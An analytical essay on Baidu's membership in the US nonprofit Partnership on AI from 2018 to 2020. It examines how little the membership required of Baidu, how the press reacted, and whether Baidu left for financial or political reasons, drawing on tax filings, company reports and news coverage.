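# Baidu and the Partnership on AI, 2018 to 2020: Joining and Leaving

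## What Baidu joined in October 2018 and what membership required

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a US nonprofit through which technology companies, universities and civil society groups write guidance on the responsible use of artificial intelligence. In October 2018 it admitted Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, as its first Chinese company. In June 2020 the press reported that Baidu had left. Both events took place during a trade and technology dispute between the United States and China, which gave them more weight than changes in a nonprofit's membership usually carry. How much weight they deserve depends first on what a company committed to by joining, which included very little that anyone could enforce.

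### The organisation

Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced PAI on 28 September 2016. According to their press release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the members planned to conduct research, recommend best practices and publish the results under an open licence, and did not intend to lobby governments. Writing for DeepMind, Suleyman described a forum for open discussion in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016) and hoped that it would also produce new models of accountability. Apple joined in January 2017, according to WARC, a marketing research service.

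The founders of the Partnership on AI (PAI) promised corporate and non-corporate members equal representation on the board, and kept that promise. In May 2017 PAI reported that Apple and six nonprofit directors had taken their seats. *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors*, a notice from November 2018, the month after Baidu joined, describes the same even split, with a director for each founding company. Baidu, which was not a founder, joined as an ordinary partner (PAI's word for a member), and the tax filings for 2018 to 2020 in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* list no director from the company.

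By then PAI had more than 70 members, according to Dai's South China Morning Post article *Baidu becomes first Chinese firm to join US-based group*. Companies were a minority in both 2017 intakes. In May 2017, eight companies joined alongside fourteen nonprofits, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. That October, PAI added four companies and seventeen nonprofit and academic bodies, including Amnesty International. Baidu was therefore joining some of the more persistent critics of state surveillance as well as its American competitors.

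Members worked in three working groups. One dealt with AI, labour and the economy, another with fair, transparent and accountable AI, and the third with "safety-critical" AI, meaning systems in settings such as medicine and transport where a failure can injure people. Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters* (August 2018) reports more than 150 participants. In *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018), PAI's executive director told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that partners opted into the groups, and that one company and one nonprofit jointly chaired each one. For example, Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation led the safety group.

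The possible outputs listed in that group's charter, Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI*, include best practices, recommendations, datasets, benchmarks and contests. The charter also raises the question of what role certification might play in AI safety, but it does not require members to adopt the group's recommendations. None of the groups had published any research when Baidu joined, according to The Verge's *US consortium for safe AI development welcomes Baidu as first Chinese member* (2018).

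### Baidu in 2018

Baidu became known for its search engine and had invested heavily in AI since 2012, when the field "was not that sexy", as its chief executive Robin Li put it in CNN's *Silicon Valley is working with China to ease fears about AI* (2018). Its best-known AI project was Apollo, an open-source platform for self-driving cars with Ford and BMW as partners. The self-driving unit worked partly from Silicon Valley. Baidu's voice assistant, DuerOS, ran on more than 90 million devices, according to Synced's *China Gets a Piece of PAI* (2018). However, Baidu was not China's dominant AI company, and The Verge pointed out that Alibaba and Tencent had recently spent more on AI.

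Baidu also had a formal role in Chinese state policy. On 15 November 2017 China's Ministry of Science and Technology announced four "open innovation platforms" for AI and assigned the one for autonomous driving to Baidu, as USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan* records. The others went to Alibaba (smart cities), Tencent (medical images) and the speech company iFlytek. Meng and Dai, in *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI 'national team'*, called the four the country's first "national champions" in AI. (The wire report in Arab News' *Search engine Baidu becomes first China firm* (2018) credits the industry ministry with the choice, apparently by mistake.)

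The title brought both benefits and obligations, according to *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019), an analysis from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The state gave the chosen companies access to public resources, which for Baidu meant space to test autonomous vehicles. In return, the companies had to carry out research, help build up the wider industry, share data and open-source software, and support smaller firms. The government also expected a progress report from each company every year. Baidu remained a private company while owing these obligations to a ministry.

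### The announcement of 16 October 2018

Some people in the industry had complained that PAI included no Chinese companies. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, published an open letter calling it unreasonable to work out rules for AI without inviting them. Synced, which quotes the letter, also cites a person familiar with the matter who said that PAI and Baidu had spent some months arranging for the company to join.

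The Partnership on AI (2018) announced Baidu's admission on 16 October, in English and Chinese. It called Baidu "our first member from China" and praised its safety work, citing a July 2018 report on the safety of Apollo. Baidu's president, Ya-Qin Zhang, said that safety, fairness and transparency "should not be an afterthought" in building AI systems, and that the company looked forward to "both sharing our own insights and learning from our international peers". Lyons called the admission "an important step toward building a truly global partnership" and said that a conversation about AI's future without China would be incomplete. The press disagreed about how significant the admission was.

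The announcement gave few details of what Baidu would do as a member. Baidu's "AI leaders" would join the existing working groups and later programmes, and contribute to their research projects. PAI named no individuals or projects. It promised to "continue to add new members in China and around the world", but the next intake, which the Partnership on AI (2018) announced in November, consisted of ten organisations from Australia, Canada, Italy, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, with none from China. This is weak evidence of a broken promise, because it was only one intake a month later, and Baidu's own entry had taken months.

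Baidu was the first Chinese company to join PAI and the first member from mainland China, but "first Chinese member" is inaccurate because two Hong Kong organisations had joined earlier. Digital Asia Hub, which joined in May 2017, is a think-tank based in Hong Kong, according to World Economic Forum's *Malavika Jayaram*, a profile of its director. A department of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) joined in October 2017, and PAI's partner page, Partnership on AI's *The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology*, lists the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research. HKUST's notice described its representative, the speech and language researcher Pascale Fung, as PAI's only Chinese member at the time, which was not quite right because Digital Asia Hub was already a member. WARC also distinguished the mainland from Hong Kong when it wrote of PAI's entry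 into the mainland.

### The eight tenets

PAI's members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" eight principles, which Partnership on AI's *Tenets* lists in full. The principles are about as old as the organisation. Within a week of the launch, McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016) mentioned eight tenets on the new website. The list is undated, but the phrases that PAI and The Verge quoted from it in October 2018 match it word for word.

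"Endeavor" is the important word in that formula. A company can try to uphold a principle, fail, and still have kept its promise.

Five of the tenets are very general promises about conduct. Members will seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible (tenet 1), educate and listen to the public (2), study and openly discuss what AI means for ethics, society, the economy and the law (3), bring in people from business who understand particular industries (5), and strive for cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers (8). It is often unclear whether "we" means each member or PAI as a whole, though tenet 5's promise to "have representation from" the business community only makes sense for PAI as a whole. It is hard to think of a Baidu product that would plainly breach any of the five.

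Tenet 6 asks for more. Its opening is as mild as the rest (members "will work to maximize the benefits and address the potential challenges" of AI), but five specific commitments follow:

- to work to protect the privacy and security of individuals;
- to strive to understand and respect the interests of everyone whom advances in AI may affect;
- to work to keep AI researchers and engineers socially responsible and alert to the effects of their technology;
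- to ensure that AI research and technology is robust, reliable and trustworthy, and operates within secure constraints;
- to oppose AI that "would violate international conventions or human rights", and to promote safeguards and technologies that do no harm.

The first three commitments are again promises to try. The fourth and fifth use stronger verbs and are demanding if taken literally, since no company in 2018 could have *ensured* that its AI was robust. The fifth is the only commitment in the tenets to oppose something. But it doesn't specify which conventions count, who decides whether a technology violates them, or what opposing it involves, so a company might satisfy it by refusing a contract or by making a speech.

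Privacy was an obvious concern with a Chinese member, given the Chinese state's use of facial recognition, and The Verge raised it at once. The concern also applied to Amazon, a founder of PAI. Synced noted that Amazon had reportedly offered facial recognition tools to US police departments and met a backlash over civil liberties. There was no agreed test for whether either company was in breach of tenet 6.

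Tenets 4 and 7 are statements of belief. Members say in tenet 4 that AI research and development must be "accountable to a broad range of stakeholders", but they name no means of holding it to account. In tenet 7 they say it is important that people can understand and interpret how AI systems operate, "for purposes of explaining the technology". A company can sincerely believe this and still sell a system whose decisions nobody can explain. The tenet does not specify how much must be explained, to whom, or for which products. In 2018 Baidu and the American members all relied on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI, and engineers often could not interpret the systems they built with it.

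Baidu also had its own principles, four of which Robin Li promoted at a conference in Shanghai in 2018. As Synced lists them, AI should be safe and controllable, give people more equal access to technology, help humans learn and grow instead of replacing them, and bring more freedom and possibility. Safety overlaps with PAI's tenet 6. PAI's tenets also cover privacy, human rights and intelligibility, which Li's list does not mention, so on paper they added to what Baidu already professed.

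### Entry, money and enforcement

PAI's *Transparency and Governance* page gives its current rules of entry. An organisation applies, the board must approve the application, and each for-profit partner then makes an annual charitable contribution. An older version of the page has the same rules. It probably dates from before October 2021, when Facebook changed its name to Meta, because it lists Facebook among the original funders. Both versions allow applications at any time of year, but that cannot have been the practice when PAI posted its *Membership* notice, in which it turned away new enquiries until early 2021.

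There is less evidence for 2018 itself. That August, the Partnership on AI (2018) directed interested organisations to enquiry forms on its website and told new members that they would take part in the working groups. Board approval is the most likely arrangement and fits with the months of talks before Baidu joined, but it is inferred from later documents.

The payment is better documented. The Verge wrote in 2018 that PAI's members funded it, and the tax filings on ProPublica show revenue of $10.2 million for that year, nearly all of it contributions. PAI spent only $3.0 million, so it did not need Baidu's money at the time. On its governance page, PAI classes corporate funding as an unconditional gift, for which the giver receives no goods or services. Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, whose text dates from 2021, calls the same payments "membership dues". The money was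 legally a gift, but in practice a company that wanted to be a partner was expected to pay it.

PAI appears to have had no audits, reporting duties or penalties to enforce its tenets. It describes none on either version of its governance page, and no procedure for expelling a member. The bylaws could contain one, but the page refers to them only for the balance of the board. The best evidence from the time is The Verge's October 2018 report that membership involved no legally binding promises. Six months earlier, Lyons had told Congress that every member accepted on joining the premise that a gulf between the developers of AI and the people it affects would limit progress and cause harm. She also described members as committed to maximising AI's benefits while addressing its challenges. She was presenting PAI to legislators interested in how AI should be governed, so she would have had good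 reason to mention an enforcement mechanism if there had been one.

The tenets may have had some value. A company that has publicly endorsed a principle is easier to embarrass, and PAI put Baidu in working groups with organisations skilled at criticising companies publicly. But such pressure works only if outsiders know what the company does, and membership did not oblige Baidu to disclose anything. Federated Hermes, an investment manager, first urged Baidu to establish and publish AI governance principles in 2019, when Baidu was already a partner (*Baidu*, 2025). PAI required nothing comparable to the annual report that Baidu owed the government as a member of China's "national team".

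## The case for a US–China bridge and the case for a symbolic gesture

Baidu took on almost no enforceable duties when it joined PAI, but a forum without rules can still be useful if it gets competitors to talk when they otherwise would not. Supporters of Baidu's admission hoped PAI would do this for American and Chinese AI companies. Sceptics doubted that Baidu belonged in such a group and suspected that it had mainly gained good publicity. Baidu stayed for at most twenty months, and its record inside PAI is a partial test of both views.

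### The argument for a bridge

AI systems spread beyond the country where they are built. A safety flaw in Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving platform, could in principle injure people far from China. PAI could not expect its guidance to influence such systems if it excluded the companies that built them.

China was also too large to ignore. Asked about Baidu for Quartz's *Chinese search giant Baidu says it cares about what AI does*, Lyons, PAI's executive director, said that PAI needed people "from across all geographies" to achieve its mission. Synced argued that Chinese companies were putting AI to use quickly in many industries and would therefore run into practical problems that American companies had not yet met. Facial recognition, for instance, was already a standard way of identifying people in China. On this view, the American members could learn from Baidu as well as teach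 it. Synced also thought that Baidu's entry might "break the ice" and bring other Chinese companies into such discussions.

The most contestable claim is that private organisations can keep talking while their governments quarrel. It is plausible because engineers from two companies can agree on how to test a self-driving car without agreeing about privacy or the role of the state, and they don't have to defend the agreement in public as diplomats would. Later events also offer some support. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that academics and some companies in the two countries have kept cooperating although their governments cooperate little. AI was not a topic at a summit between the two presidents until 2023. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) records that China stayed out of the governments'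 joint statement at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the pledges for companies.

However, the most prominent software example in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* is Microsoft Research Asia, a lab Microsoft set up in 1998. Microsoft had commercial reasons to run it, so its survival is poor evidence that a voluntary ethics forum would last. The lab's first head was Kai-Fu Lee, who later protested at China's absence from PAI, and Baidu's president, Ya-Qin Zhang, had also led it. Some of the personal ties between the two industries were therefore much older than PAI, and Baidu's membership may have been more a result of such ties than a source of them.

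The former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying wanted a China–US partnership on AI but thought it required better relations between the governments, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. If she was right, PAI could not have achieved much in 2018, however well it ran its working groups. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence* argues instead for cooperation among "like-minded democracies" and accuses China of reserving the benefits of AI for its national champions, of which Baidu was one.

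### How the press and scholars read it

Reuters' *Baidu- The first Chinese firm to join U.S. artificial intelligence ethics group* (2018) placed the news "amid wider political clashes over AI competition". The longer version in Arab News reported that the US government was discussing tighter security reviews of advanced technology because it feared that China would gain access to technology of military importance. Yet it also reported that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all opened AI research labs in China within the previous year, despite tightening censorship, and had attended a Chinese ministry's AI forum in September. Baidu and other Chinese companies had opened labs in the United States. These ties support the idea that business contacts can survive a political dispute, but they also mean that Baidu did not need PAI to meet American companies.

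CNN's headline said Silicon Valley was "working with China", a broad description of one company joining a nonprofit. The article itself was more cautious. CNN described technology as central to the trade war, repeated the Trump administration's accusation that Beijing was stealing American companies' secrets, and noted that China had banned some of the companies Baidu was joining. It also described Chinese police using facial recognition to catch suspects at concerts.

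None of this appears in China Daily's *Baidu becomes first Chinese member of US-led AI alliance*. The state-owned newspaper mostly followed PAI's announcement, including its praise for Baidu's products and the company's safety work on self-driving cars. Readers would have learnt that a group including Apple and Amazon considered Baidu responsible, but not why anyone might disagree.

Scholars have paid the case little attention. The clearest discussion comes from Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, who wrote while Baidu was still a member. They suggested that PAI "may be considered truly global" and cited Baidu as part of the evidence, along with UN agencies, the BBC and the free-speech group Article 19. They based this judgement on the membership list and did not examine what Baidu, or any other member, did inside PAI. They also observed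 that the AI principles Chinese companies had endorsed lacked legal force, as was true of such guidelines in other countries.

### The argument for a gesture

Quartz called Baidu an "odd candidate" for a group concerned with the harms of AI, because the company had a reputation for caring more about fast innovation than about its effects on society. Quartz also mentioned that Human Rights Watch, itself a PAI member, had criticised Baidu for discriminatory job advertising. That complaint was about hiring rather than AI, but it did little to support Baidu's new promise of fairness.

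Baidu had reasons to want a better reputation. Critics said its search engine was too commercial or gave biased results, and according to Synced, the company hoped to avoid a similar backlash over AI. Joining PAI helped its reputation from the first day, whether or not Baidu ever sent anyone to a working group. The same was true of every other company in PAI, and a company that wants a good reputation may behave better to keep it.

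The more serious objection is that Baidu had little freedom to act on the commitment PAI's members made to oppose AI that would violate human rights. Baidu ran a search engine under Chinese censorship, and China's National Intelligence Law broadly obliges companies to work with the intelligence agencies, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes. (The same passage credits the law with making Chinese companies cooperate more on surveillance technology, but an aside in a paper on aerospace is weak evidence for a causal claim.) A company in this position might quietly decline to build a surveillance system, but it could hardly denounce the government for wanting one.

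Baidu's public record is consistent with this objection but doesn't prove it. In May 2019 Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and several elite universities supported the Beijing AI Principles. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) presented them as ethical standards for research and a call for international cooperation. So Baidu endorsed general principles at home as well as abroad. But neither the coverage of its membership nor PAI's publications mention Baidu objecting to any use of AI by the Chinese state, including the police facial recognition that CNN had described. This is weak evidence about what happened in private, since a company that resisted a government request would have had good reason not to say so.

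A related worry is that American partners lend respectability to Chinese policy. Caster argues in *Apple-Baidu Partnership Risks Accelerating China's Influence Over the Future of Generative AI* that deals with Baidu help to normalise Beijing's "authoritarian model of digital governance". The argument concerns a commercial partnership with Apple and applies only weakly to PAI, where Baidu was an ordinary member without a board seat.

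Defenders of Baidu's admission can reply that American members fell short of the tenets too, and that a standard that disqualified Baidu would also have disqualified two of the founders, Amazon and Microsoft. Both were among the world's best-known sellers of facial recognition, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), and Amazon's dealings with US police had already caused a backlash by the time Baidu joined.

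This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Baidu was uniquely unfit to join, but it does not fully answer the point about freedom. In May 2019 San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all PAI members, led or supported such bans. During the mass protests of June 2020, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling the technology to American police. Both companies were open to public campaigns and could refuse to sell to the police without fear of the state, while Baidu had much less room to do so. The protests and campaigns also seem to deserve the credit for the change, since PAI took no position on whether anyone should use facial recognition.

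### What Baidu did inside PAI

When Baidu joined, Zhang said that the company's "AI leaders" would take part in PAI's working groups, China Daily reported. There is no public sign of what they did there. The fullest account of the period is Partnership on AI's *Letter from the Founding Executive Director* (2020), a review of 2019 dated 30 January 2020. It covers a report on the risk-scoring software that US courts use, a project on documenting machine learning systems, a steering committee on AI and the media, and research by PAI's own staff. It also includes admiring quotations from people at Sony, the BBC and several nonprofits, and credits DeepMind with funding a fellowship. Baidu's name appears once, in the list of partners at the end, and the review mentions no Baidu author, employee or pilot project.

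Some of this work had little to do with a Chinese company. The courts report was about American criminal justice, and PAI took partners to Montgomery, Alabama, to learn about slavery and mass incarceration. But Baidu could plausibly have contributed to the work on documentation or manipulated video. PAI was willing to name companies that helped, and Lyons later cited Facebook and Microsoft for taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes.

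Baidu may still have contributed without being named. VentureBeat found that PAI "rarely divulges" which members contributed to its policy papers, so Baidu's staff may have attended meetings and commented on drafts without any public record of it. The evidence is much stronger against a prominent role than against a modest one.

Synced had hoped that other Chinese companies would follow Baidu into PAI, but they did not in the fifteen months after it joined. PAI added 21 partners in 2019 and by January 2020 had more than 100, from 13 countries, but Baidu was still the only one from mainland China.

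In the same letter, Lyons named Beijing among fourteen cities where PAI had brought members together in 2019. She gave no date, subject, host or guest list, and no other account of the event has surfaced. It may not have been a workshop, since PAI reported holding its 25 workshops that year in only eight cities. Baidu, which has its headquarters in Beijing, would have been an obvious host, but nothing confirms that it was. PAI did publish an account, *Co-Creating the Future of Responsible AI*, of its all-partner meeting in London that September, which more than 200 people attended.

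PAI came closest to the US–China dispute in its 2019 paper *Visa Laws, Policies and Practices*. The paper argued that officials should judge skilled applicants as individuals, not use nationality as a barrier, and refuse applicants on security grounds only when there is a specific and credible threat. It also rejected the idea that restricting everyone from one country protects trade secrets, because thieves can steal data over a network from anywhere and often work inside the company they rob. These were pointed arguments for an American nonprofit to make while the US government was accusing China of technology theft. Chinese researchers stood to gain if governments followed PAI's advice.

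Even so, the paper did not defend Chinese researchers in particular. Its main example was a workshop at a 2018 AI conference in Montreal, where over half of the African invitees had their visas delayed or refused. One of its proposals was for members of bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to create a special visa for AI experts moving between them. This would have left out China, which does not belong to the OECD. PAI admitted that such a scheme would miss some of the world's talent and called it a first step.

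PAI thanked people from organisations including the Allen Institute for AI, the Canadian company Element AI and Georgetown University for their help with the paper. None of those it named was from Baidu, though other contributors asked to remain anonymous. PAI also warned readers not to take the paper as the view of any particular member. The paper shows that PAI was prepared to criticise restrictions that hurt Chinese researchers while it had a Chinese member, but not that Baidu was involved.

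### Access Now's resignation

The best testimony on whether PAI changed companies' behaviour comes from Access Now, an international digital rights group that joined in 2019 and resigned about a year later, in October 2020. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said it hoped to help create and enforce ways of holding companies to account, and warned that ethical principles were only a first step towards binding safeguards.

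In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in PAI. It had not found that PAI "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a complete ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that PAI's members disagreed too much for PAI ever to support one.

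In an interview with VentureBeat, Lyons replied that changing an industry takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement, and named the deepfake contest as her example. She also believed PAI's work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled these problems internally, but declined to say which companies.

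Access Now was one member with an uncompromising position, and some groups that also opposed facial recognition stayed in PAI. Access Now's disappointment about the ban shows little about PAI's influence on companies, because PAI had never promised to support one. Its remark about companies' attitudes deserves more weight, because it had spent a year in meetings with them. Lyons, who had good reason to produce a counterexample, cited a contest that companies could enter without changing how they treated anyone. PAI may have influenced companies in private, but outsiders cannot check this.

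The letter does not mention Baidu or China, and Baidu had reportedly left four months earlier. Access Now was willing to raise concerns about Chinese companies. *U.N. backs down on partnership with Tencent* describes how it joined other groups in pressing the United Nations to examine the human rights effects of partnerships like the one the UN had planned with Tencent. Its complaint about PAI concerned corporate members in general. If PAI had little visible effect on American companies that helped found it and sat on its board, it is unlikely to have had much on Baidu.

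## Why Baidu left: cost or politics

Membership required very little of Baidu beyond an annual contribution, so the company may have left simply by not making the next one. That would help explain why there is so little record of its exit. Observers have attributed the exit to either money or the dispute between the United States and China, and both explanations rest on a few quoted sentences.

### What is known of the exit

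WIRED broke the news in June 2020, and the other press accounts draw on its report instead of adding original reporting. An AI News article was out by 19 June, when the blog brianobrienny (2020) reposted it under the title *Baidu ends participation in AI alliance as US-China relations deteriorate*. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, credits WIRED. IndiaAI, an Indian government website, ran an undated account with the same Baidu statement that AI News had quoted, and gave no source for it.

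The accounts contain two statements, one from Baidu and one from Lyons at PAI. Baidu, quoted by IndiaAI, said that it shared PAI's vision and added, "We are in discussions about renewing our membership". Lyons said that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and "hopes to be able to resume membership in 2021". The two don't quite match, since discussions about renewal might have brought Baidu back within weeks, while Lyons expected it to remain out for the rest of the year. But both describe a lapsed membership, rather than a resignation on principle like the one Access Now sent PAI four months later.

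Baidu's statement, as quoted, never mentions money. AI News and IndiaAI both wrote that Baidu had cited financial pressures, and quoted the statement as if it supported this. The Batch went further, reporting without a quotation that Baidu had complained about high membership fees. In these accounts, the only named source for the financial reason is Lyons, who was relaying what Baidu had told PAI. She was well placed to know what Baidu had said, but not necessarily whether it was the real reason, and she had an interest in an amicable account that allowed for Baidu's return.

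No announcement of Baidu's exit has surfaced from PAI or Baidu, in English or Chinese. PAI's annual report dated 30 January 2020 lists Baidu among 23 for-profit partners. The next report, dated 10 February 2021, lists 17 industry partners without Baidu and does not mention the departure. Together with the press coverage, these lists put the exit between roughly the end of January and the middle of June 2020. That period includes both the first months of the pandemic and several American measures against Chinese technology companies, so the date does not show whether Baidu left because of cost or politics.

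### The cost explanation

PAI does not publish what each partner pays. The Batch relayed WIRED's estimate that a company pays a few hundred thousand dollars. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 provides better evidence. It lists the year's fourteen largest contributions without naming the contributors. Seven were exactly $400,000, one was $300,000, and the other six ranged from $500,000 to $1.1 million.

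The seven identical sums look like a standard rate. But some of the fourteen may have been charitable foundations, and the rest of PAI's revenue that year came to less than $700,000. PAI had 17 industry partners at the end of the year, so at least a few must have paid far less than $400,000. Baidu's contribution could have been anything from a small sum to the apparent standard rate, and $300,000 is an illustrative figure.

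Baidu's business was getting worse. Its *Form 20-F*, the annual filing with the US securities regulator, shows that revenue grew by 5% in 2019, to $15.4 billion, but operating profit fell from 15.5 billion yuan to 6.3 billion (about $0.9 billion), and net income attributable to the company fell from 27.6 billion yuan to 2.1 billion (about $0.3 billion). Then the pandemic hit advertising, Baidu's main source of revenue. For the first quarter of 2020, Baidu (2020) reported an operating loss of $62 million, with total revenue down 7% from a year earlier and online marketing revenue down 19%.

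Business Day (2020), carrying a Reuters report, called this the biggest year-on-year fall in revenue since Baidu went public in 2005. It also mentioned growing competition from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which had launched its own search engine. Baidu's forecast for second-quarter revenue ranged from a 5% fall to a 4% rise, and the company warned that it could predict very little, so "a weaker financial outlook" was a fair description.

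Whether the outlook explains the exit is another matter, because the sums involved are so different in size:

$300,000 ÷ $15.4 billion ≈ 0.00002, or 0.002% of Baidu's revenue in 2019.

Baidu took in that much about every ten minutes, so it could clearly afford PAI. Even $400,000 would have been under 0.003% of its revenue. At the end of March 2020, the company held $20.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had spent $185 million that quarter buying back its own shares, or about $2 million a day, and its board had recently approved up to $1 billion of further purchases.

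The cost explanation doesn't depend on that claim, though. Companies rarely weigh a small payment against total revenue. They give each department a budget, and a manager who has to cut it by a third looks for things nobody will miss. Baidu was making cuts of this kind. Its selling, general and administrative expenses fell by 36% in the first quarter, to $544 million, a saving of around $300 million, or a thousand times the illustrative contribution. Baidu attributed the fall mainly to lower spending on promotion, sales channels and staff. An American ethics forum in which it had no visible role would have been easy to drop.

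This reply depends on which department paid the contribution. Baidu's spending on research and development rose by 7% over the same period, so the argument from departmental cuts is much weaker if the money came from the research budget. No public source shows whether it did.

If Baidu's only problem was cost, PAI might also have been able to solve it. PAI ran a deficit of $1.1 million in 2019, but according to its tax return it began 2020 with net assets of $12.8 million, so it could have afforded to postpone or reduce one partner's payment. There is no evidence that Baidu asked for this or that PAI offered it. If PAI did offer and Baidu still left, cost would be a poor explanation.

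### The political explanation

The Batch reported that experts thought the exit had more to do with rising tensions between the United States and China than with money, and IndiaAI wrote much the same. Neither named an expert or gave evidence beyond the general state of relations. Relations were undoubtedly bad:

- **9 October 2019.** The US government added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gives the reason as their part in the repression of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies and eight were companies, among them the facial recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. Another was iFlytek, which belonged to China's AI "national team" alongside Baidu. Baidu itself was not among the 28.
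- **15 May 2020.** The government restricted the use of American technology to design and make chips abroad for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, as US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* explains. Huawei had been on the Entity List for a year.
- **20 May 2020.** The Senate passed a bill that could remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges.
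- **Later in May 2020.** The government announced that it would add 33 more Chinese companies and institutions to the Entity List. VOA named the AI company NetPosa and the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 among them.
- **15 June 2020.** Fourteen countries, including the United States, and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a body of governments committed to human rights and democratic values. China was not a founding member.

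(IndiaAI's own version of this history is unreliable in places. It counts six companies in the October 2019 additions, and dates the chip restrictions to March.)

The Senate bill affected Baidu most directly, because Baidu's shares trade on Nasdaq. Arnold & Porter's *Congress and Nasdaq Propose Rules that May Result in Delisting* (2020) explains that the bill would ban trading in a company's securities if its auditor had gone without oversight by the American audit regulator for three years. The bill would also make companies certify that no foreign government controlled them, according to Flatley and Bain (2020), who named Baidu and Alibaba among the companies it could affect. The Senate approved it by unanimous consent, but it still had to pass the House of Representatives, and the three-year period meant that no delisting was imminent.

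Baidu's reaction was less clear. On 21 May Reuters reported, citing three anonymous sources, that the company was considering leaving Nasdaq for an exchange closer to home. Baidu told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that this was "just a rumor", according to Wency Chen's *Baidu denies intentions to delist from Nasdaq*. But in Chen Jia's China Daily article *Baidu not worried by possible US ban on stock listing* (2020), Robin Li said that Baidu was "not so worried" about irreparable harm to its business but was discussing internally whether to list elsewhere, including in Hong Kong. He told the Xinhua news agency "we are indeed very concerned", as Tudor-Ackroyd reported in the South China Morning Post. The remarks are compatible, since Baidu could list in Hong Kong without leaving Nasdaq, and a company can be concerned about a bill without expecting irreparable harm.

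This episode suggests the most plausible version of the political explanation, which is that Baidu expected to depend less on American investors and so had less need for the good reputation it gained from PAI. But no source reports that anyone at Baidu reasoned this way, and even the possible move from Nasdaq had a commercial motive. Reuters' sources said Baidu thought American investors undervalued it, and its shares had fallen more than 60% from their May 2018 peak.

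Direct pressure from Washington is a less convincing explanation. Baidu was not among the October 2019 additions to the Entity List, the chip rule concerned Huawei, and the Senate bill was about audits. None of these barred Baidu from belonging to PAI. On 15 June the government even published a rule that let American companies share certain technology with Huawei itself in bodies that write technical standards, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, because it did not want its own restrictions to keep American companies out of that work. The same officials seem unlikely to have pressured a nonprofit for discussing AI ethics with Baidu. But companies sometimes pull back further than the law requires, and some of PAI's American partners may have become uncomfortable with Baidu's presence without saying so publicly.

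Beijing may also have pressured Baidu to leave. Li belonged to the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the country's leadership, and gave his China Daily interview just before the committee's annual meeting opened. Baidu also reported to a ministry as part of the "national team". The Chinese government had plenty of ways to tell Baidu what it wanted, but there is no sign that it wanted anything in particular about PAI, and the state-owned China Daily had welcomed Baidu's admission in 2018.

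GPAI is unlikely to have caused Baidu's exit. Despite its similar name, it is separate from PAI, and its members are governments. It launched four days before the AI News article appeared, and by the time of the article Baidu had already explained its finances to PAI. The launch may have encouraged journalists to see Baidu's exit as part of a wider split, as IndiaAI presented it.

The timeline is consistent with Baidu leaving PAI over politics, but also with it leaving to save money. Baidu had joined during a trade war between the US and China, and relations between the two governments kept getting worse afterwards. Whichever month Baidu left, a journalist could have linked its departure to some recent American measure.

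### Evidence that separates the explanations

On 30 June 2020, less than two weeks after the AI News article, the Open Invention Network (2020), based in North Carolina, announced that Baidu had joined. Its members license their patents on Linux and related open-source software to one another without royalties, and joining is free. Google, IBM and Sony, all partners in PAI, help fund the network.

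Baidu's decision to join the network publicly at this time is good evidence against a general retreat from American organisations. It also fits the cost explanation, since Baidu was leaving a group that charged for membership and joining one that did not. But it is only weak evidence against a narrower political worry about PAI. The network offers a concrete legal benefit and doesn't ask its members to take a position on surveillance or human rights, so Baidu could have been happy to share patents with American companies while no longer wanting to sit in a forum on AI ethics with Human Rights Watch.

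PAI's partner lists are more informative, although the press accounts of Baidu's exit could not have used the February 2021 list. Of the 22 other for-profit partners listed in January 2020, six were also gone by then: Cogitai, Element AI, Ernst & Young, Health Catalyst, PayPal and Salesforce. The New York Times is not counted because it had only moved to a new category for media. None of the six was Chinese. Cogitai and Element AI were start-ups, which can drop off a list because another company buys them. Ernst & Young, PayPal and Salesforce were large businesses that could easily have afforded membership.

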